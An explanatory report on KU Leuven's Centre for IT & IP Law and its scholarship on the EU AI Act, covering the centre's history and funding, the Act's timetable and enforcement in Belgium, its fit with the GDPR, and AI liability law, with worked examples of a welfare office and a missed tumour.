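# KU Leuven's Centre for IT &amp; IP Law (CiTiP) and its scholarship on the EU AI Act

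## What is CiTiP, and what is the law it studies?

The Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) is a research unit in the law faculty of KU Leuven, a Dutch-speaking university in Belgium. Its researchers study intellectual property and the law and ethics of information technology. In recent years they have written extensively on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Some interpret its text or compare it with data protection and liability law. Others try out its requirements with organisations or do the legal work in EU-funded technology projects.

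### The centre and the people who run it

CiTiP took its present form on 1 July 2014, the starting date in researchportal.be's *KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)*, its entry in the Flemish research database. It grew out of two older Leuven centres, the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law & ICT (ICRI) and the Centre for Intellectual Property Rights (CIR). BIPT's *The Council*, a page of biographies from the Belgian telecoms regulator, describes CiTiP as "formerly ICRI and CIR". Membership dates in the Flemish database also fit a merger, since the media and technology lawyer Peggy Valcke and the intellectual property scholar Marie-Christine Janssens both joined on the day the unit began, according to researchportal.be's *Peggy Valcke* and researchportal.be's *Marie-Christine Janssens*.

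CiTiP's roots go back to 1988, when the law faculties of KU Leuven and UFSAL, a small Brussels university, launched CIR, according to the French national library's record *Centre de recherche en propriété intellectuelle*. CiTiP counts its anniversaries from 1989 and held a thirtieth-anniversary conference in October 2019, which LEFIS's *CiTiP 30th anniversary* announced.

CiTiP's tie to imec, a Leuven research institute best known for chip technology, comes from ICRI. *The Interdisciplinary Centre for Law & ICT à Louvain* (2013), a blog's reprint of ICRI's description of itself, lists ICRI as a founding member of IBBT, a Flemish institute for digital research. IBBT later became iMinds, which merged into imec in 2016. Today imec's *CiTiP* describes the centre as an imec research group at KU Leuven, which is why some biographies write "imec-CiTiP". The staff still belong to the law faculty,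 and the university was the employer when the centre advertised for research associates in KU Leuven's *RU CiTiP* (2024).

AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*, a profile on a European AI platform, puts CiTiP's size at over 80 researchers, while imec's page gives over 85 and BIPT's about 100. That is a large group for a law faculty. AI4Europe's profile lists artificial intelligence and autonomous systems first among CiTiP's fields, ahead of data protection, health, intellectual property, media and telecoms, and cybersecurity. The Flemish database's profile does not mention AI, which suggests that AI became a leading subject for CiTiP only recently.

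Valcke has worked at the centre or its predecessor since 1996 and received a doctorate in law from KU Leuven in 2003. She was the law faculty's vice-dean for research from 2020 to 2024, and in 2022 and 2023 she advised Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission. She also heads the Belgian delegation to the Council of Europe committee that negotiated an international treaty on AI, according to her profile at CERRE, a Brussels think tank. In the literature on the AI Act, she is known for co-editing a 2024 commentary.

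Jan De Bruyne came to the subject from liability law. His doctorate, defended in September 2018, was on the liability of third-party certifiers, the firms that vouch for someone else's product. He joined CiTiP as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2019 and is now professor of IT law and head of the centre, according to his Singapore Management University profile, *Jan De Bruyne*.

De Bruyne runs CiTiP, and Valcke shares in its direction as a part-time professor. In the university's records, researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne* lists him as the person responsible for the unit since 1 January 2024, and Valcke's entry lists her as a member. Her own profiles, including *Prof. P. Valcke* on the site of IViR, the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, describe her as co-director, and BIPT's page lists her on CiTiP's board of directors. De Bruyne took over in the same month that Valcke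 took up a post at BIPT.

### Who pays for the work

Most of CiTiP's money comes from competitive research grants, and the Flemish database lists each project's funder. Ten projects on Valcke's list began between November 2023 and February 2024, and De Bruyne's entry shows ten more from 2022 to 2024. Nine of these twenty receive money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Six run on the university's "own budget", a category that covers endowment, enrolment fees and gifts. KU Leuven's special research fund supports two. The Research Foundation Flanders, the Flemish department for economy, science and innovation, and an unnamed private sponsor abroad fund one each. The private sponsor's project is a study of media pluralism.

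The two largest groups of projects differ in subject. All nine Horizon projects build or test technology, such as livestock tracking, cloud computing or AI that runs on small devices, and the lawyers are one partner among many. The six own-budget projects all study legal questions, including one on regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which a company tests an AI system with guidance from an authority) and one on product liability for AI.

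None of the twenty listed funders is a technology company, so there is little evidence here that industry is buying conclusions, although the lists omit the sums and the names of gift donors. Horizon projects raise a subtler problem, because the CiTiP lawyer works alongside the engineers whose system needs the legal review, and a critical report can delay the whole consortium. The European Commission, which proposed the AI Act and enforces part of it, also manages the programme. Project reports therefore call for more careful reading than articles funded by the university itself, though this is no reason to dismiss either.

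### Whose views are CiTiP's?

CiTiP has no official position on the AI Act. The opinions on its blog are signed and should be attributed to the individual writers, who do not all take the same view. Arno Cuypers found loopholes in the Act's ban on predicting crime from profiles, in a post that CiTiP announced on Bluesky in 2025. Vladimir Apraxine wrote that companies have far more influence than civil society organisations in shaping the rules for generative AI. Eyup Kun was more optimistic, arguing that the logs the Act requires of high-risk systems would become a useful source of data for detecting cyberattacks.

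Blog posts are also short and published quickly. They are good evidence of what a researcher thought at the time, but weaker evidence than a journal article or a study with participants.

Some of KU Leuven's work on the AI Act comes from outside CiTiP. The main example is Nathalie Smuha's. She is a legal scholar and philosopher widely known for her arguments about the Act and fundamental rights. According to researchportal.be's *Nathalie Smuha*, she belonged to the university's Institute for European Law until February 2021 and to its Institute of Private International Law from March 2021. She joined CiTiP in September 2023, so her 2021 papers on AI regulation predate her time at the centre.

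Smuha has since left CiTiP. The University of Toronto's *Nathalie A. Smuha* lists her as an assistant professor of law there and dates her part-time professorship at KU Leuven to 2023–2025. The Flemish database still shows an open-ended CiTiP membership, apparently because nobody has closed the entry. Her 2025 chapter on the Act with Karen Yeung is harder to attribute to CiTiP, because she was then a member but also held teaching posts at New York University and Columbia. It is fairest to describe the chapter as the work of two scholars, one of whom had a tie to the centre.

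### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. It bans the practices in the highest risk category, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons).

The next category is high-risk AI systems, which are legal but subject to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness or supporting police work. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do.

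Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it reaches the market. The deployer, a person or organisation using the system under their own authority in a professional capacity, has fewer duties, including following the instructions and assigning someone competent to oversee the system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and the firm that sells it is the provider. act legal's *Trustworthy AI in Europe*, a law-firm guide, lists four other roles, including importer and distributor, but says most companies will probably be providers or deployers.

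Transparency duties apply to some systems whatever their risk class. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must carry a label.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems, have their own rules. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it for weaknesses, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

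These rules were always going to start in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed the later stages through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 and the Council approved it on 29 June 2026, according to *AI rules are changing again* in the Belgian legal newsletter Lexgo. The regulation was meant to simplify the Act and smooth its introduction. Its main change to the timetable was to delay the high-risk rules by sixteen months for the sensitive uses and by a year for products.

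| Date | What starts | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | unchanged |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions | unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties begin; enforcement against providers of new general-purpose models | unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 |
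| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Claeys & Engels. In August 2026 the Flemish Knowledge Centre Data & Society, in which CiTiP takes part, published *brAInfood*, an updated timeline for organisations that had planned around the old dates.

These dates also affect how to read CiTiP's work. Much of what lawyers have written about the Act concerns its rules for high-risk systems. As of December 2026 those rules do not yet bind anyone, so claims about how they will work are interpretations or forecasts. An article from before July 2026 may also give an outdated starting date, even if its legal argument is unaffected.

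### Enforcement in Belgium and Valcke's other post

The European Commission and the member states split responsibility for enforcing the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. For AI systems, each member state had to name two authorities by 2 August 2025. The market surveillance authority checks systems and can act against unlawful ones, and the notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems.

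Belgium missed it, although its government has chosen a candidate, the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications (BIPT). BIPT is the federal telecoms regulator and already coordinates the supervision of online platforms. The coalition agreement for 2025–2029 provides for it to receive powers under the AI Act, according to BIPT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Note de politique générale* (2026), a ministerial policy paper of 26 January, describes BIPT as preparing for a central, coordinating role as both market surveillance and notifying authority. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, still listed Belgium among six member states without any designated authority. Nine had named both authorities by then, and twelve were in between. In April, Brando Benifei, who co-chairs the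 European Parliament's working group on the Act, had warned national parliamentarians that this decentralised model carries risks, as Keuten (2026) reported to the Belgian Chamber in *Échange interparlementaire*.

Valcke sits on BIPT's four-member executive board, the Council. The Belgian government approved her six-year appointment on 27 October 2023, as FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister's *Benoeming van de voorzitter en de leden van de Raad* (2023) announced, and she started in January 2024. She appears to still hold the seat. She co-signed the foreword to BIPT's annual report, published in May 2026, and her International Institute of Communications profile, *Peggy Valcke*, still listed both the BIPT seat and the CiTiP co-directorship in September. According to BIPT, Council members work full time, so she holds her professorship in addition to a full-time job.

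If Belgium carries out its plan, Valcke, a co-director of CiTiP, will help run the authority that applies the law her colleagues interpret. BIPT lists independence "without conflicts of interest" among its values. The overlap does not prove a breach, but it could become awkward if a CiTiP researcher advised a project whose AI system BIPT later had to inspect, or published a reading of the Act that a company then cited against the regulator. Valcke's portfolio at BIPT covers the legal service, human resources and network security, while another Council member, Bernardo Herman, is responsible for surveillance. This gives her some distance from individual inspections, although a legal service is likely to have a say in how a regulator interprets a new law. Providers of general-purpose models are largely unaffected by this problem because they answer to the AI Office. If Valcke serves her full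 term, to January 2030, she will be on the Council when both sets of high-risk rules take effect.

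## Does the AI Act protect fundamental rights, and how does it fit with the GDPR?

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. Until then, if a public agency's software wrongly flags someone as a fraudster, that person has to rely mostly on older law. The most useful is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Much of CiTiP's scholarship on AI and fundamental rights is about where the two laws overlap or leave gaps.

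### What the GDPR requires of AI developers and users

In *AI Meets the GDPR*, a chapter of a Cambridge handbook edited by Smuha, CiTiP's Pierre Dewitte (2025) first considers whether the GDPR applies. The regulation covers any information about a person who is identifiable by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. Its scope therefore grows as technology improves. A dataset that nobody could link to individuals last year may become personal data once better tools, including AI, can match it with other records. A trained model can also count as personal data, because some attacks reveal whether a particular person was in the training set.

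Dewitte treats data with names replaced by codes as personal data in all cases. The EU's Court of Justice has since taken a slightly narrower view. In September 2025, in a case about the Single Resolution Board, it held that such data need not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of reversing the coding.

The next step is to work out who must comply. Most duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data. A processor, who works on the controller's instructions, has fewer. Dewitte recommends splitting an AI project into phases and identifying the controller in each. Suppose a software company trains a credit model and a bank uses it to score loan applicants. The company is the controller for the training data. The bank is the sole controller for its customers' data, even though the company designed the model. If the company runs the scoring on its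 own servers, it is also the bank's processor.

AI is hard to reconcile with several of the GDPR's basic principles. A controller needs a legal ground for using data and may not reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the original one, yet developers often train models on data that people gave for something else. Clearview AI scraped photographs from the internet to build a face-search engine for police and other clients. The Italian, Greek, French and British regulators fined it for lacking a valid ground, even though the pictures were public. Controllers must also use no more data than the purpose requires, which is difficult when models improve with more data and even more difficult when a model has no fixed purpose. Dewitte recommends settling the system's goal before collecting any data, dropping variables that add little, and running the model on the user's own device where possible.

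Controllers must also tell people in advance how their data will be used and answer individual requests for access. When an important decision is fully automated, they must give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dewitte reports a long dispute over whether this includes a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Three weeks after the chapter appeared, the Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that people can demand an explanation of how the automated procedure used their data to reach the result.

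Finally, controllers must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. AI that scores people nearly always meets that threshold. Dewitte concludes that the GDPR does not block AI, because its open wording lets regulators adapt it to new cases. That seems legally right, although a company may not learn how regulators interpret the wording until one fines it.

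### Where the two laws do not match

The main reference work on the AI Act with a CiTiP editor is *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary*, edited by Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan, Nikolaus Forgó and CiTiP's Peggy Valcke and published in November 2024. It covers the Act article by article, and each chapter gives its own author's reading rather than CiTiP's. The book predates both the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions and the 2026 amendments.

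Several of the mismatches appear in *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"* (Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2025), a reply to a Commission consultation. It came from d.pia.lab, a group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that studies impact assessments. One of the seven authors, Cesar Augusto Fontanillo Lopez, also belonged to CiTiP, but the centre did not sign it.

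EU law now has two definitions of biometric data. The GDPR counts data about someone's body or behaviour as biometric only if they allow or confirm that person's unique identification, and the AI Act drops this condition. A shop that uses a camera to infer customers' moods without identifying them therefore processes biometric data under the Act but arguably not under the GDPR. Conversely, the GDPR treats biometric authentication, such as a fingerprint check at a door, as sensitive, while the Act leaves it off the high-risk list. Calvi and colleagues ask which definition prevails, especially in policing, where the Act's biometric rules and EU data protection law share a legal basis.

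Recital 14, in the Act's preamble, calls for interpreting "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR. But applying the GDPR's identification condition would exclude much emotion recognition from the Act, which explicitly regulates it. The Act's wider definition looks deliberate, and the conflict is probably less serious than the submission suggests, since each definition can apply within its own law.

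The submission also finds a mismatch between Article 9, on risk management, and recital 65. Article 9 makes providers evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss, but the measures it then requires address only the risks of the intended use. Recital 65 expects providers to mitigate both kinds of risk. A recital cannot override an article, so a provider could defend the narrower reading. It could not ignore misuse altogether, because Article 14 requires human oversight that also guards against foreseeable misuse. The submission also raises the question of when a risk that emerges after sale becomes "known", which matters because Article 9 ties the provider's duty to known and foreseeable risks.

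### An example: AI in a welfare office

Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, and some private deployers, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Calvi and colleagues propose building it on the GDPR's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A deployer would attach its existing DPIA to cover data protection and part of the right to privacy, then assess the remaining rights. The 2024 text supports this approach by providing that the FRIA should complement a DPIA that meets some of the same duties.

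If a welfare office buys software to score benefit claims and recommend refusals, that software is high-risk because the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The office is the deployer under the Act and the controller under the GDPR.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Law | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
| In force | since 2018 | from 2 December 2027 |
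| Starting point | the use of personal data | the use of the AI system |
| What the office must set out | the processing, why it is necessary and proportionate, the risks, the safeguards | how and how often it uses the system, which groups it affects, likely harms, human oversight, complaints |
| Who hears about it | the data protection authority, if a high risk remains | the market surveillance authority |

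In the DPIA, the office would ask whether it needs each piece of data, such as a claimant's nationality or past addresses, and how long to keep it. Even if the answers are satisfactory, the software may still make more mistakes about seasonal workers, whose income varies from month to month. In the FRIA, the office must identify that group, describe what happens to people who wrongly lose their rent money, and say who will put the mistake right.

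The division is less clear than the table suggests. The GDPR covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general, so a thorough DPIA should already deal with discrimination. In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, as Dewitte recounts, the tax administration used a machine-learning system to build faulty fraud profiles, which led to thousands of people losing support, and the data protection authority fined it under existing law. The FRIA adds a list of questions the office must answer. According to the submission, that list should be designed to resist box-ticking and full automation, and multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity may not be enough when rights conflict. A risk score cannot settle whether quicker payments for most claimants justify more wrongful refusals for a few, because that is a question of proportionality.

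GDPR Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a benefit has such effects, so the article applies if the software rejects claims on its own. According to Dewitte, it also applies if a caseworker approves every recommendation without any real power to change it. The office could not rely on consent, since people who need the money are hardly free to refuse, so it would need a statute that authorises the practice and protects claimants.

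If the caseworker reopens the file and reassesses it, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies. Article 86 of the AI Act can still give the person a right to an explanation, because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human took them. Calvi and colleagues suggest that the explanation should cover what happened, how it happened and why it was legitimate. They also ask whether a person can use both articles at once and how the supervisors would coordinate. In Belgium, the same refusal could involve both the data protection authority and, if the government carries out its plan, BIPT.

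### Who is responsible in a shared data space?

Responsibility is harder to assign in a data space, where many organisations share data under common rules, than in the case of the welfare office, which has one supplier. The EU wants data spaces for health, transport and other sectors, and MyData Global (2022) lists KU Leuven as a partner in the Data Spaces Support Centre, a project that helps to set them up. The project's guide for organisers, *Regulatory Compliance*, says the AI Act is unlikely to apply directly to a data space. The Act still matters because developers may obtain training data for high-risk systems there.

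A second guide, the Data Spaces Support Centre's *Types of Participants (Participant as a Trigger)*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell who is a controller, joint controller or processor when an intermediary arranges the data sharing. In May 2025, CiTiP announced two posts by Marta Musidlowska and Matteo Frigeri on the same problem. One covers controllers and the other processors, and they examine accountability at the different layers of a data space.

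In *Initiating interdisciplinary research for future-proof data protection*, a 2024 workshop paper, CiTiP's Michiel Fierens argues that the Court of Justice's rulings on joint control are so broad that almost anyone can qualify as a controller. As a result, he says, organisations may become controllers unexpectedly, while those with real influence exploit the confusion to pass on their duties. He is also sceptical of Dewitte's recommendation to split the processing into steps, because it adds more complexity and nobody has said how the parties' responsibilities should balance across the whole.

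Dewitte and Fierens may both be right about their own cases. Dewitte's phases suit a chain in which one firm trains a model and another uses it. In a data space, participants keep reusing and refining each other's data, so the phases have no clear end. Fierens would require more influence before someone counts as a controller, and would use machine-readable records to show who did what. These records would help a regulator reconstruct events, but they wouldn't settle who decided the purpose of the processing, which is the legal test.

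Participants in data spaces have some guidance, including *Approach to data spaces from GDPR perspective*, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) addressed to controllers and processors. In *The Data Control without Controllership Conundrum*, KU Leuven scholar Ducuing (2025) asks whether individuals could become controllers of data about themselves, which would place a controller's duties on the people the GDPR protects.

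### Crime prediction and emotion recognition

The Act's prohibitions ought to be its strongest protection for fundamental rights, but two CiTiP posts from June 2025 argue that they leave too much out. In one, Arno Cuypers discusses the ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime. The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and it exempts tools that support a human assessment already grounded in verifiable facts about a crime. According to CiTiP's summary, Cuypers fears that opaque tools, biased data and vague wording will still let authorities label people as future criminals.

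The narrow reading of the ban is sound. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also finds that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. A tool that combines a profile with one relevant fact may fall outside it. The think tank adds that systems outside the ban count as high-risk, which would subject them to duties on data quality and human oversight. The Omnibus has since delayed those duties, so the gap in protection is wider for now than assumed in the post.

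Police forces do use such tools. Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital prediction* (2025) draws on research from Belgium, France, Germany and Spain and describes systems that forecast where crimes will occur or profile people as criminals. This is good evidence that police still use predictive tools, but weaker evidence that anyone is breaking the law, because the ban concerns predictions about individuals and many of these tools rank neighbourhoods. Cuypers's opening example, a British project to predict homicides, falls outside EU law.

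Tatiana Duarte writes about emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals. The AI Act bans it in workplaces and schools. Elsewhere, including in policing, it is legal but high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* confirms. Duarte asks whether the science can support a robust system, and whether police use is compatible with a fair trial.

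Recital 44 of the Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, supports this argument by referring to the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability". The software has the same weaknesses in a police interview room as in an office, and a wrong inference there could do more harm. The other reason for the workplace ban is the imbalance of power between employer and worker, and the imbalance between the police and a suspect is, if anything, greater.

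One could reply that high-risk systems must be accurate and robust, so a tool without a scientific basis should fail the Act's requirements even though no article bans it. A peer-reviewed chapter, *The AI Act as a Safeguard for Equality of Arms*, treats the Act as a protection for defendants in cases built on data-driven policing. But the chapter covers more than emotion recognition, and accuracy duties only protect a suspect if somebody enforces them. Duarte has the better case on emotion recognition, because lawmakers who thought the science too weak for job interviews needed a reason to allow it in criminal investigations, and the recital doesn't contain one.

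### Who writes the codes and standards?

Many of the Act's duties are general, and other documents fill in the detail. Providers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, and providers of high-risk systems can follow harmonised standards. Authorities presume that high-risk systems that meet these standards comply with the requirements the standards cover. The people who draft these texts therefore decide much of what the Act means in practice. In a two-part post, Vladimir Apraxine argued that the Act does nothing to stop companies from dominating the drafting, and urged civil society groups to engage with the bodies in charge.

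Attendance figures support Apraxine. According to the European Partnership for Democracy, civil society organisations made up 11% of participants in drafting the code, and nearly half came from industry. The drafts give some indication of influence, which attendance does not measure. In April 2025 a group of civil society participants protested that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material, into an appendix of voluntary measures (5Rights Foundation, *Civil society’s urgent warning*, 2025).

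The code became final in July 2025, just after Apraxine's posts. The human rights group WITNESS, which participated in the process, called the final code more balanced than the drafts in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, but objected that private interests had still come first. So the pressure seems to have had some effect, though all three accounts come from organisations with a stake in the outcome.

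Standards raise a harder problem. EU product law assumes that politicians make the political choices and standards bodies only work out technical details. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) argued that the AI Act breaks this division, because deciding how much bias is tolerable is a political choice. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next* is more optimistic about the process, arguing that Europe needs its own standards because the Act brings in fundamental rights. But it expects civil society to bring legal expertise and a willingness to find consensus with large technology companies, which takes staff and money that few campaign groups have.

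### Is product safety the right model?

The broadest criticism comes from Smuha (2025), in *The European Union’s AI Act*, a chapter written with Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham. Smuha was a member of CiTiP when it appeared. She and Yeung argue that the Act treats AI like a toy or a lift, as a product to check before sale, although AI often works as part of an institution. They also argue that the Act puts trade ahead of protecting people, leaves critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress, and lets providers decide for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list is really high-risk.

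Smuha and Yeung also think the exceptions are dangerous. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a suspect in a serious crime, among other purposes, if a court or independent authority approves. They warn that governments can install the cameras everywhere to be ready for such cases, and that it is then easy to use them for other things.

Some of this criticism applies less to the final text than to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which gave affected people no rights. The Act now includes the FRIA and the right to an explanation. It also limits the provider's discretion, since a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. The provider of the welfare software therefore could not exempt it from the high-risk rules, but could still certify it without any outside check, as the Act allows for most listed systems.

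The case for product safety is stronger than the chapter suggests. Rights that depend on complaints help people who know that software judged them and have the means to object, and the Dutch families' case shows how long that can take. A check before sale also protects people who never find out that software judged them, and it reaches the company that designed the system. In Dewitte's bank example, the GDPR places the main duties for scoring customers on the bank, which may be unable to inspect the model, while the AI Act makes the model's developer responsible for data quality and testing. The EU also had limited room for another approach, because its power to regulate AI rests mainly on the treaty article about the internal market. Smuha and Yeung themselves think the Act may be open to challenge for going beyond it.

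Product rules work best on faults that a developer can measure and fix. They can require the welfare software to have a low error rate and to make no more mistakes about seasonal workers than about anyone else. But they cannot determine whether the state should stop a family's income because of a score, so claimants still depend on the GDPR, national law and the courts for that. Smuha and Yeung are right that the Act would be a poor substitute for those protections, but it is a worthwhile addition if authorities check what providers certify.

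## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Authorities can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the money does not go to the people the company harmed, and the Act gives them no right to damages. They must rely on liability law, which is mostly national. The Act can still help them, because a court may treat a breach of the Act's duties as evidence of fault.

CiTiP's head, Jan De Bruyne, co-wrote an article on self-driving cars and Belgian liability law in 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

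### Why AI makes harm hard to prove

In a claim based on fault, the claimant normally has to prove that the defendant acted wrongly, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the wrong caused the damage. In a product liability claim, the claimant normally has to prove a defect instead of fault.

*Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence* (De Bruyne and Ooms, 2025), a chapter in the Cambridge handbook edited by Smuha, explains how AI complicates liability for harm. Victims can seldom see why a system produced a given output, and few have the expertise to find out. Some systems keep learning after sale, so it is unclear whether an unpredictable result counts as a defect. If it does, product liability law allows the manufacturer to argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A system may also combine code, data and hardware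 from different firms, and the victim has to work out whom to sue.

Opacity can even help the defendant. Belgium's new liability code, in force since January 2025, excuses people who could not possibly have complied with a rule. The code does not settle whether this covers a provider, who might argue that nobody could foresee what a black-box system would do. A court could reply that anyone who sells a system known to be unpredictable should foresee some harm.

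### The Commission's two proposals

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to make such claims easier. One became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which replaces a law from 1985. The other, the AI Liability Directive, never passed.

| | Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | a defective product, without proof of fault | fault, largely as national law defines it |
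| Main defendant | the manufacturer | whoever was at fault, including the system's user |
| Harm covered | death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to non-business property or data | whatever national law compensates |
| Evidence a court can order | relevant evidence the defendant holds, if the claim is plausible | evidence about high-risk systems |
| What a court can presume | a defect, its causal link to the damage, or both | a causal link between the fault and the system's output |
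| Status | member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 | withdrawn |

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. De Bruyne and Ooms call this surprising but essential. It is a large change for Belgium, where, according to the law firm CMS, software generally counts as a product when supplied on a physical carrier but not when downloaded. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the old ones will govern existing software for years. Belgium also has to revise its Civil Code, which did not yet match the directive when the Belgian law firm Altius published *The new Product Liability Directive*.

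A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts can now take into account a product's ability to keep learning. They can also consider the period after sale if the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, counts this change as part of a complete overhaul of the 1985 law. De Bruyne and Ooms still find the test vague. People expect a great deal of safety from AI in a hospital, but a judge may have no comparable system or fair human comparison to measure it against.

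The presumptions are meant to fill that gap. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The 2022 draft, which De Bruyne and Ooms describe, also required proof that the product had contributed to the damage, but the final text dropped that condition. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

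The AI Liability Directive would instead have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, within the limits of what was necessary and proportionate. If they refused, the court could have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. Once a fault was proven or presumed, the court could also have presumed that it caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage.

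### What De Bruyne and colleagues made of them

*The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing, 2023) is CiTiP's fullest assessment of the Commission's two liability proposals. A first version appeared in CiTiP's working paper series three weeks after the Commission published them. De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing welcome both proposals but find unclear terms, uncertainty about the claimant's position and about how the proposals fit with other EU laws, and many problems of interpretation in the fault-based regime. They object more fundamentally that the Commission tries to use the Product Liability Directive to cover every liability problem with AI, which disconnects the directive from the idea of a product.

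That objection has held up well. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (June 2026) needed three separate legal routes to bring chatbots and social media within the directive. Its proposed test is whether the provider gives users a software tool, which is a product, or uses software to deliver a service, which is not. A companion chatbot clearly counts as a product under this test. The Court of Justice will have to decide harder cases.

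De Bruyne criticised the proposed AI Liability Directive's treatment of "fault", which it tied to breach of a "duty of care". De Bruyne and Ooms point out that Belgian law uses careful behaviour as a standard for judging conduct after the event, and that many scholars deny that a general duty exists beforehand. The proposal also left open whether the claimant had to show that the harm was foreseeable, and whether the wrongdoer had to have acted freely and with understanding. Belgium's new code no longer lists free will and understanding as part of fault, which would have removed one obstacle, though some Belgian scholars think the requirement still applies through the list of excuses.

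A directive works only through national law, so if Belgian and German judges read "fault" differently, the same accident can lead to compensation in one country and nothing in the other. Schollaert and De Bruyne (2023), in *Voorstel Richtlijn AI-aansprakelijkheid*, saw this risk of unequal treatment because the proposed directive harmonised only part of the rules on proof.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read lung scans. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees. Ten months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan and has since spread.

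The patient can bring a product liability claim for physical injury against the software's manufacturer without having to show that anyone was careless. If the hospital developed the software itself, it may be liable as the manufacturer. The European Law Institute bases this view on the Veedfald case, in which a Danish hospital used a defective fluid made by another hospital under the same local authority.

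The missed tumour does not prove a defect, because even a good system misses some. The patient needs to know how often this system misses tumours, and which kinds. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose its test results if the claim is plausible. If the results show a much higher miss rate than the manufacturer advertised, the patient has a strong argument, since the way a company presents a product shapes what people may expect from it. A breach of mandatory safety rules would also help the patient's case, but the AI Act's rules for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, so for now the breach would have to be of medical device law.

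To prove causation, the patient must link the defect to the missed diagnosis, and the missed diagnosis to the worse outcome. The manufacturer will say that the radiologist made the decision. The European Law Institute expects this to be a particular hurdle where software only prompted a human to act, and leaves the question to national law.

The patient can also sue the hospital or the radiologist for fault, such as relying on the software without looking properly at the scan. If the court cannot tell whether a careful reading would have changed the outcome, Belgium's new code allows partial compensation in proportion to the probability that the fault caused the damage. If the loss is €200,000 and that probability is 40%, the patient receives €80,000.

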